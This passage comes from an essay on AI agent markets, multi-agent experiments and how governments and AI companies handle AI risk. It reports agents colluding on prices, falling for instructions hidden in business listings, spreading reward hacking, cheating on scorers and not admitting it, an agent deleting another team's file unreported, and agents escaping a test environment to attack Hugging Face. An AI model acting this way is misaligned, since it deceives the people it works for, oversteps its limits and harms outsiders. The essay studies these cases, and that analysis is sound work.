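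An AI disaster might look more like Covid. If an American model crippled hospitals in China, for example, Chinese leaders might suspect an attack, and each government could conclude that it needed stronger AI of its own, which would speed up the race. Governments could lower that risk by agreeing in advance how to investigate an accident and who would share which evidence. Such an agreement would require governments to give up far less than a limit on AI itself would, so it is more like the measures that people have managed to take in time.

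## What AI agents and AI companies do when they compete

Researchers can run a small economy of AI agents many times and change one rule at a time, which historians can't do with the Industrial Revolution. These experiments test fairly directly whether agents find a good arrangement when nobody directs them. They are less informative about whole societies, because the games are short and the experimenters decide in advance who can be harmed.

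### Barter, money and managers

Imas and Krishnan gave each agent in a group one good and a wish for a different one. Each agent could take one action per round and succeeded if it got the good it wanted. Barter worked with only a couple of agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half the trades succeeded.

A direct swap works only if each side wants what the other has. If each agent wants another agent's good, chosen at random, a match is certain with two agents. But with twelve, the agent holding the good you want has only a one-in-eleven chance of wanting yours, so most agents need a chain of swaps through others.

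Imas, an economist, and Krishnan, who writes about AI and economics, then tried other arrangements. A central planner helped slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs also helped little, and the agents never came to use them as money, although they could explain in conversation why money would be sensible. When Imas and Krishnan set up an exchange for agents to post bids and offers in a common currency, the success rate rose to 100%.

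This supports Hayek's view that prices can coordinate people better than a planner can. But Hayek also believed that people had stumbled on the price system without designing it, whereas the experimenters had to build one for these agents. Agents might still develop money in a longer experiment, since these had only a few rounds and people had thousands of years. The exchange also had no friction, unlike any real exchange.

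*Why Coase needs Hayek*, a post on Krishnan's blog Strange Loop Canon, reports a related experiment. It compared three ways of getting AI models to do 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In the first, a strong model worked alone. In the second, a directing model split each task among three workers, criticised their answers and revised the result. In the third, a market, three models bid for each task, and if an answer failed, the task could go to another bidder.

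| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Score on reasoning tasks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | 7.1 | $1.34 |
| One model alone | 7.2 | 5.1 | $1.69 |
| Directing model with three workers | 6.7 | 5.2 | $5.33 |

The director cost about four times as much as the market and did worse. Strange Loop Canon attributes the market's advantage mostly to second attempts. On one probability problem, for example, only the market runs produced the right answer. A director that could hand a failed task to another model might have done equally well. Good prices do not explain the market's advantage. The models judged their own abilities poorly, so their bids contained little information, and no model took the task in 4 of the market's 15 coding runs. With only 15 tasks, one or two lucky answers could change the ranking.

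We can't learn much from either experiment about harm to outsiders, because each task had one customer and the score measured only how well the models served that customer. A market of agents might write a factory's software for a quarter of what a director would charge but do nothing to reduce the factory's smoke.

### Shopping with too many choices

Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a more realistic market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own AI agent. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent had to search for restaurants, ask about details that weren't in the listings, and pay for an order. A purchase counted as useful only if it met every requirement, and a lower price made it more useful.

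The researchers compared the agents with simple rules, such as buying from the cheapest restaurant that has the right dish. Most of the leading models of the time beat that rule, even with an imperfect search tool. When the researchers gave agents the three best matches at the start, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. This is good evidence that agents can find out things customers would otherwise have to phone to ask.

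More choice made the results worse, however. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slow ones. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. In some conditions, agents accepted the first offer every time.

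Some agents were also easy to cheat. Businesses could hide instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions, or invent awards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both tactics almost completely, but hidden instructions often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business.

This is discouraging for economists who hope that agents will compare thousands of options, though the models are now more than a year old and newer ones may wait for more offers before choosing. The simulated market also never changed, so agents couldn't learn from bad meals. A platform could fix part of the problem by collecting offers for a minute and showing them together, but somebody would have to decide to do that.

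### Sellers who keep prices high

Agents sometimes coordinate well without anyone directing them, and this can be bad for everyone else. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four AI sellers in a simulated market for 200 rounds. Each agent set a price every round and saw its rivals' past prices. The agents couldn't communicate, and Lee instructed them only to maximise long-run profit. Lee used the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, in 11 combinations with 20 runs each.

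Each unit cost 1.00 to supply. If the sellers competed fully, the price would be 1.33 and each would earn 0.08 a round. If they acted as a monopoly, the price would be 2.05 and each would earn 0.20. But if one seller cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, it would earn 0.34 and its rivals would each earn 0.08. Keeping prices high is therefore a collective action problem for the sellers.

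Markets made up only of Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. Gemini markets captured 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Higher prices hurt customers. Fewer than 2% of them would buy nothing at the competitive price, compared with 24% at the monopoly price.

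On average, having sellers use different companies' models did not significantly affect how well they kept prices up, though prices were less collusive when all four sellers used different models. Gemini agents tended to raise the price, while Claude and DeepSeek agents stayed slightly below it and earned more. GPT agents earned the least.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that the result depends heavily on how patient the agents are. Identical patient agents raised prices by 22% with one model and 57% with another, while short-sighted agents cut prices. So some markets of AI sellers may not behave like Lee's. But a firm that wants long-run profit has good reason to use a patient agent.

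Lee also cites some evidence from real markets, in a study of German petrol stations in places with only two competitors. Margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, which is hard to find when no person intended one and the machines never exchanged a message. In another experiment Lee describes, telling AI agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

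### Sharing a lake

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, is the best-known test of whether AI agents can look after a common resource. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its rules. In one version, agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. Each round, every agent privately decides how much to take. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 units, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5. The game lasts at most 12 rounds, and the agents can normally talk between harvests.

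If five agents each take 10 units a round, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so each agent has 120 after 12 rounds. If each takes 20 in the first round, they empty the lake and get nothing more. If one takes 20 while the others keep taking 10, the lake runs out in the third round. So the agents have to understand the arithmetic and restrain anyone who takes too much.

In 2024, only a small fraction of the models avoided depleting the lake. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures happened because the models didn't think through the long-term effects of a harvest. That suggested better reasoning would solve the problem.

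Newer models have not reliably kept their groups alive. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested eight of them on a harsher variant of the experiment, in which the agents themselves may not survive. With reasoning switched on, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents lasted 10.8 rounds on average, while groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents lasted only 2.8. Even the Sonnet groups ended with an average of 1.4 survivors. None of these models is among the strongest available in December 2026, and the reported percentages suggest that each was run only about five times.

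Reasoning might also make cooperation harder, because an agent that reasons well about its own interest will notice that somebody else could punish free riders. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes an experiment in which agents could pay to punish those who didn't contribute to a common fund. Models built for reasoning avoided paying for punishment and took advantage of the others more often, which left the whole group worse off.

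Putting one agent in charge isn't an obvious remedy either. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) argues that an elected leader can help a group of agents manage a shared resource. But in the harsher lake game, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents lasted 3.6 rounds in a "dictator" condition, compared with 7.8 with reasoning switched on and no dictator. These results come from a few runs of one small model, so they are weak evidence about dictators in general, but they do suggest that putting an agent in charge helps little if it doesn't understand the lake.

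### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that reward hacking, which means cheating on a task so that the work passes an automated check, spread among AI agents that could see each other's work. This is almost the opposite of what car companies do when a rival's brakes fail, which is to check their own. Vaid registered the plans in advance and ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total.

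When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated, about the same as in the first round. On new problems, with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

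In these experiments, the main penalty for getting caught was having the work rejected. Fines or a loss of future business might deter more agents, as they do people. But the result is a reason to doubt that a community of agents will correct itself just because its members can see each other's mistakes.

AI agents have also organised themselves quite effectively outside an experiment on cooperation, and harmed an outsider in the process. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Instead they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Agents in the test also escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

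### Training models to win an audience

The agents in most of these experiments did not change between rounds, but companies keep retraining their models on whatever succeeds. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what such training does to honesty. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about the news. For each job, a model wrote two competing messages, and 20 people simulated by another AI model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages and compared it with the original.

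The trained models usually won more often, and in nine out of ten comparisons they also produced more harmful material. On social media, Qwen's share of contests won rose to 57.5%, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

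The headline percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. After the 189% rise in disinformation, more than 95% of the posts still contained none. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%. For the sales task, the abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deception, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%.

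Human judges also preferred a trained Llama model's sales text to the untrained version in 520 of 925 cases. But neither they nor the simulated customers received the product. A real customer whose watch case turns out not to be silicone can return it and leave a bad review, which would make lying less profitable. A voter or a reader of false news rarely gets such a clear correction. The experiment is therefore most relevant to markets where buyers can't check what they were told, and probably exaggerates the problem in markets where they can.

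### An economy by accident or by design

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether they emerge on their own or someone builds them for a purpose, and by how "permeable" they are. A crisis among the agents can spread to human businesses and savings if the economy is permeable, but not if it is impermeable. The researchers expect the default to be an economy that is both emergent and permeable, with AI agents buying and selling in the same markets as people.

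One warning comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered much of the loss within about half an hour. Automated traders reacted to one another's sales much faster than any person could follow. Researchers still disagree about whether these programs started the crash or only made it worse. An automatic five-second pause in one of the main futures markets helped to stop the fall, and regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares. The pause worked because somebody had built it in beforehand, as people would not have had time to agree on one during the crash.

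AI agents could negotiate rents, deliveries and wages at similar speeds, which Tomašev and colleagues call high-frequency negotiation. They also cite early studies in which more capable assistants got better deals for their users. Krier wants everyone to have an agent to bargain for them, but a person with a cheap agent could lose small amounts to people with better ones thousands of times a year.

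The proposed remedies are mostly barriers and rules that somebody would have to set up in advance:

- **A separate currency.** Agents would trade in their own money, and people would supervise its exchange for ordinary money. A crash in the agents' currency would then do less damage outside. Complete separation would be useless, because agents that could never affect the human economy couldn't book anyone a hotel.
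- **Auctions.** Agents would bid for scarce resources such as computing power. If every user's agent started with the same budget, wealthy users couldn't simply outbid everyone else.
- **Closed trials.** In high-risk sectors, agents might have to prove themselves in a sealed market before they could enter an open one.
- **Mission economies.** Designers could reward agents for progress towards a public goal, such as a scientific discovery.

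*Virtual Agent Economies* argues for these designs without testing them. The experiments give the general approach some support, since agents did better with an exchange that people had built and colluded less under outside enforcement. But these were small markets with one designer, who could change the rules at will. In the real economy, companies that profit from fast trading or high prices would have reason to oppose such changes.

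### Whether customers reward honest agents

Companies may have their own reason to make agents trustworthy, because customers don't want to pay for work that only looks finished. If this pressure is strong, the market could stop agents from cheating without any regulator.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, lets readers compare models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios and 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. The table gives some of the results that Gray Swan and Faisal report.

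| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low figures at the top show that companies can build capable agents that rarely cheat, at least in these scenarios. Market pressure has not yet forced every company to do so, as the high figures at the bottom show. A model that cheats in more than half its runs would have been very hard to sell if most buyers had known about the cheating and refused to accept it.

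The figures don't show why the best models do well. Customers may have demanded less cheating, but developers also have their own reasons to reduce it, because a model that cheats on tests is harder to train and evaluate, and an incident like the one in July is embarrassing. Results also vary widely within companies. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Opus model improved from 14.1% to 4.1% between versions. Companies responding to customers could explain this, but so could better training methods.

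Buyers would also have trouble identifying the most trustworthy model. The margins of error are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published cheating rates for five older models on cybersecurity tasks. On these tasks, Anthropic's two models cheated less often, in 7.8% and 9.1% of runs, compared with 11.4% to 14.1% for OpenAI's three, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results. AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they didn't always admit to cheating.

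The ranking changes again for other kinds of trustworthiness. Gray Swan also tested whether attackers could hijack an agent with instructions hidden in the material it reads. Google's newest models were among the most resistant, while attackers succeeded against one Nvidia model 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". It is too early to know whether it will, because buyers have had these figures for only a few days. A convincing sign would be companies moving their business away from models with high cheating rates, paying more for honest ones, or writing maximum rates into contracts. Some AI developers do pay Gray Swan to test their models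 privately for faults, though they may do so as much for regulators or their own engineers as for customers.

Users notice some failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. The most common complaint, in about 43% of reports, was overeagerness, where an agent did more than anyone had asked. An AI classifier rated 121 of the reports as severe. The reports are unverified, don't show whether users switched to another company, and leave out failures that users never noticed.

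Even well-informed customers will put too little pressure on developers if somebody else suffers the harm. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and reported nothing. The person who gave the instruction got the space and might have been satisfied.

Suppose a cheap agent costs $1 a task and cheats 20% of the time, while an honest one costs $3 and cheats 1% of the time. If each instance of cheating costs the buyer $5 to fix, the cheap agent costs $2 a task in total and the honest one $3.05, so a sensible buyer chooses the cheap one. Now suppose each instance also costs other people $20. The full cost per task is then $6 for the cheap agent and $3.25 for the honest one. Better information wouldn't change the buyer's choice, but a rule that made the buyer pay for the damage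 to others would.

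## How good leaders and institutions are, and how that changes the answer

A legislature or regulator would have to make any rule requiring buyers to pay for the damage their agents do to others, and the officials involved might be careless, badly informed or too close to the companies. Much of the case for planning therefore depends on how well leaders and institutions are likely to perform. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, asked whether the world's most powerful decision-makers would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without any special effort by people worried about it.

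### An argument for hope

Muehlhauser set out an optimistic argument that he did not himself accept. He took its structure from Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, who did not necessarily accept the details either. It has three steps:

- Advanced AI will probably give visible signals before it arrives. Progress in vision, speech and games had mostly been smooth, and new ideas usually take years of tinkering to pay off.
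- If elites see the signals, they will probably take safety measures. Governments have dealt with the risk from asteroids and spend heavily on climate change. AI would also endanger the elites themselves, so even selfish leaders have a reason to act.
- If elites take safety measures, these will probably be good enough. Leaders can find the best experts by simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes. Early AI systems could help make later ones safe, and rivals can overcome an arms race.

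All three steps have to hold, and Muehlhauser had doubts about each. He put the chance of getting no visible signals above 10%. He also thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, as with the 2008 financial crisis and climate change, and that their safety measures would probably fall short.

In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser answered his own question with "probably not" and collected other people's opinions. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but it contains a useful disagreement about incentives. Anna Salamon, a colleague at MIRI, pointed out that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, so everybody has a reason to prevent it. The economist James Miller replied, in effect, with a story about a racehorse. The horse will probably lose, so you don't bet on her. Then you learn that the world will end if she loses, so you bet everything, because any money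 you kept would be worthless if she lost.

Miller's reasoning works for a small investor, whose money hardly affects whether anybody builds the dangerous system, but not for a company that could prevent the disaster by staying out. Most people who finance or work on AI are somewhere in between, which makes this another collective action problem.

Two of the other opinions were predictions that people can now check. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that human-level AI was coming, and he expected governments to grow more concerned as this became clear. He also expected each problem of controlling AI to follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes, so that people could learn as they went. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, expected people to scramble to slow AI down at the last minute, probably too late to matter.

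### Two crises

MIRI then asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, how well policymakers had handled comparable dangers. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarises the findings. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI at about the human level or above. Sinick and Muehlhauser agreed on six ways in which a past case could resemble it:

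- The danger arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
- The world has little experience with it.
- A good outcome requires difficult global coordination.
- People have to do a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Most of the cases were poor analogies for AI. Climate change threatens poor countries much more than it threatens the people who make policy. Solar storms could damage power grids and satellites, but even the highest estimate Sinick found, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, compared with the roughly $13 trillion that the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone. Smallpox had been around for millennia before anyone tried to eradicate it.

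The financial crisis was a closer match. It hurt most businesses and workers, and probably many people in power, yet those in power failed to prevent it. Sinick saw two causes that could recur with AI. First, senior officials seem to have been overconfident and to have neglected unlikely disasters. For example, they dismissed Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, although she headed the US agency that regulates futures trading. Second, some risks fell outside every agency's responsibilities, so each could assume that another would deal with them. But the match was imperfect, because hardly anyone's life was at stake and some of the bankers involved received large bonuses. Sinick called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will cope with AI.

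The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better test of whether fear for their own lives makes leaders careful, because a nuclear war would have killed many of them and their families. Sinick found that they still made many poor decisions before and during the crisis. Self-interest may have helped to end the crisis, but it didn't prevent it. The risk was very large even if the chance of all-out war was only 1%. If such a war would have killed 200 million people, a 1% chance of it amounts to two million deaths on average.

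This is mild evidence, because Sinick drew mainly on one book about the financial crisis, by the economist Alan Blinder, and described his look at Cuba as only a guess. Anyone who looks through famous crises will also find many failures, because a financial crisis that regulators prevent in time doesn't get a name. Sinick's brief look at the ozone layer suggested that policymakers may have acted surprisingly quickly. In Muehlhauser's collection, he said he was optimistic, partly because nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

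### When a leader dies in office

We couldn't tell from even a complete list of crises whether better leaders would have avoided them, since anyone in office in 2007 might have missed the coming financial crisis. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tests whether individual leaders affect economic growth. Simply comparing growth under different leaders is misleading, because growth also affects who stays in power. Voters tend to remove presidents during recessions, and coups are less common in good times. The paper therefore looks at leaders who died in office from causes such as heart attacks or plane crashes, which can happen at any point in the economic cycle.

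Jones and Olken identified 57 national leaders between 1945 and 2000 who died in office from illness or accident and whose countries had suitable data. They excluded assassinations, which political or economic trouble might have provoked. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero, as one would expect if successors are as likely to be better as worse. So Jones and Olken looked at how widely the changes varied. The variance of the changes, a measure of their spread, was 31% larger after a death than at other times. It would have been about the same if leaders made no difference. They calculated that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six, adds about 1.5 percentage points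 a year to growth. After ten years, that would make an economy 16% larger than it would otherwise have been.

The effect came from autocracies, where the same difference in quality changed growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. Among autocrats, leaders mattered most where there were no political parties or legislature to oppose them. In their data, income per person in China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year afterwards. In Mozambique, it shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

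Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, objected that fifty-seven deaths is a small sample, and that a leader's sudden death can disrupt a country whoever takes over, which would look like an effect of leadership. They therefore used every change of leader in data going back to 1876. They measured how closely growth followed leaders' terms in office, then shuffled the order of each country's leaders a thousand times and measured again each time. The real order fitted better than all but three of the shuffled ones. They too estimated the effect at about 1.5 points and found little sign of it in stable democracies.

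Elected leaders may still matter even if replacing one with another changes little. Elections and parties might keep out the worst candidates, so that those who reach office are of similar quality. A random person in the same office might do far worse.

Recognising a good leader is much harder than showing that leaders matter. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much 650 leaders, each in office for at least three years, had contributed to growth, and could distinguish the contribution from zero for only about 45. Average growth during a leader's term, the measure most voters and journalists look at, was a worse guide than assuming that all leaders were equally good. The 2020 version of the paper reports more variation among autocrats than among democratic leaders, but growth in autocracies is also more erratic, so good and bad autocrats are no easier to identify.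 Berry and Fowler, however, describe Easterly and Pennings as finding that leaders matter at least as much in democracies.

None of these economists studied how leaders handle a new and dangerous technology. Jones and Olken looked for effects on war and found none, but wars were too rare in their sample for that to be very informative. Their result on growth is still relevant to AI because it suggests that the quality of leaders matters most where few people can check them. If a plan gave a small group control over the world's AI chips, the outcome would depend heavily on who was in that group, and the evidence from growth suggests that we might not be able to tell in advance whether they would be any good.

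The heads of AI companies may be different. Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance on measures such as cash flow and return on assets. But few of the decisions reflected in ordinary company accounts resemble deciding whether to pause training a dangerous model.

### Signals that people could see

Muehlhauser's first premise has held up well. AI's abilities have improved publicly for years, and groups such as METR measure them regularly. Anthropic has told potential investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). There have also been smaller failures to learn from, as Christiano expected, including an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July.

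These are mostly signs of what AI can do, and it is much harder to tell what a model would do if it had the chance. Muehlhauser also assumed that researchers would understand why their systems worked, but companies now train models with enormous numbers of adjustable parameters and can explain only parts of the models' behaviour.

A president who chose AI advisers by their Nobel prizes would learn that the question is serious, but would get mixed advice and still have to decide what to do. Three of the 2024 winners are Geoffrey Hinton (physics), Demis Hassabis (chemistry) and Daron Acemoglu (economics). Hinton and Hassabis both signed a 2023 statement that treated extinction from AI as a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, while Hassabis is still building AI as head of Google DeepMind. Acemoglu expects AI to have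 much smaller effects.

### What governments have done

In July 2025 the White House published a plan with 103 recommendations for winning what it called a race for global dominance in AI. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that by August 2026 federal agencies had responded with new standards, model evaluations and grants. This was deliberate planning by a capable government, but its aim was to speed up AI development.

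Attention to safety came later. In January 2025 President Trump had revoked an order that required developers of the largest models to report safety test results. In June 2026 he signed one that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. A consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) attributes a delay in signing to objections from industry figures, including the investor David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI. The details of the review process were confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the president to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

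On 29 September, after a series of safety failures, the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). The one-page accord covers internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

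The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies and agreed the ones listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company should have formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. All this remains voluntary, and nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

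The dates are an improvement, because journalists and investors can see on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor. They will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor is independent and has access to the important evidence. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the task force in charge also has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

The European Union chose binding law. Its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The delay was defensible, since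 it would have been foolish to enforce rules that companies didn't yet know how to follow. But it also shows how slowly a large institution can move, since the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Public testing institutes have been quicker. Britain set up the first in 2023, and the United States followed. They can test models before release and publish results that embarrass a company, as AISI did in July with the cheating rates it published. But they depend largely on companies' consent for early access, and they cannot stop a release.

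So elites did notice the signals and take measures, which fits the argument for hope. In the United States they changed course within about 17 months, which is fast compared with the case of Britain's factory inspectors. They mostly chose the measures that cost the companies least.

### What companies have done

The record of company leaders is also mixed, sometimes within the same company. According to Basu, The New York Times revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its top models that month, at what its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call "a real competitive cost". Altman also postponed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

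Some companies have let outsiders examine their safety claims. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without the parts it wanted to keep secret. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

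In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models' misalignment would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed Anthropic's report in October. Its best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give models good aims. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had withheld some evidence from the public version, and that evidence led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

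Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critic see that evidence and publish such a verdict. But if a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the reassurance lasts only until the next, more capable model. Anthropic could have ignored the review without breaking any rule.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more ambitious proposal in November, calling for limits across the whole industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He would measure a model by its perplexity, which is how uncertain it is about the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of this figure, called the loss, on its own unpublished code.

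The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes a proposal under which companies would not go below an agreed loss until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a particular standard. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Altman and Brockman also want safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

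Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and several objections. Each company tests its models on different private code, so nobody can compare the scores. A limit on this measure would also restrict only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies would then put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful results, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5, because of differences in the later stage.

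Kaplan's objections to the measure are convincing, but they aren't reasons to reject a limit. The exchange was constructive because two fierce rivals published sensitive figures and discussed how they might restrain themselves. Kaplan also suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay had proposed. So far, the companies have agreed on no measure, limit or penalty. If they only talk while their models improve, Wei Dai's prediction of a late scramble could come true.

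### Judging officials and companies alike

OpenAI proposed the measure it had been using privately since at least 2019, and Anthropic's objections would leave Anthropic free to continue until somebody found a better measure. Neither fact proves insincerity, but people who discuss planning often suspect self-interest on only one side. Someone who wants strict controls may assume that company heads care mainly about winning, but that the officials who run the controls will care only about the public. People who trust markets may expect companies to deal honestly with their customers while assuming that officials want power.

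Public choice theory, which applies economics to politics, begins by rejecting this double standard. James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics for his work on it, described it as "politics without romance". Like people in business, politicians and officials want income and status as well as the public good, and politicians also want re-election. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz made a related criticism of his colleagues, that they compared real markets with an ideal government instead of a real one.

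The 30-day review may be an example of what these economists expect. A few companies would each lose a lot from a longer wait, so they have good reason to lobby against it. Millions of people might each gain a little safety from it, but few of them will ever hear about the draft. However, 30 days may be long enough for a useful test, and a longer wait would delay valuable products. We can't tell from the change alone whether the companies won the argument or used their influence.

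Officials and companies with similar motives can behave differently because they face different checks. Customers can leave a company that treats them badly, but many won't notice when it harms somebody else. Voters can remove a government, but they rarely reward it for preventing a disaster. Governments also have armies, prisons and the power to tax, so a selfish official can usually do more damage than a selfish manager. That difference may shrink if advanced AI gives a company the means to influence elections or defend itself against the state.

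If we allow for bad leaders when we judge a plan, we should also allow for them when we judge an unplanned transition. A president who would abuse a treaty on AI chips could still abuse AI in the police and the army if there were no treaty, and a reckless chief executive could do great harm in an unrestricted race to build AI.

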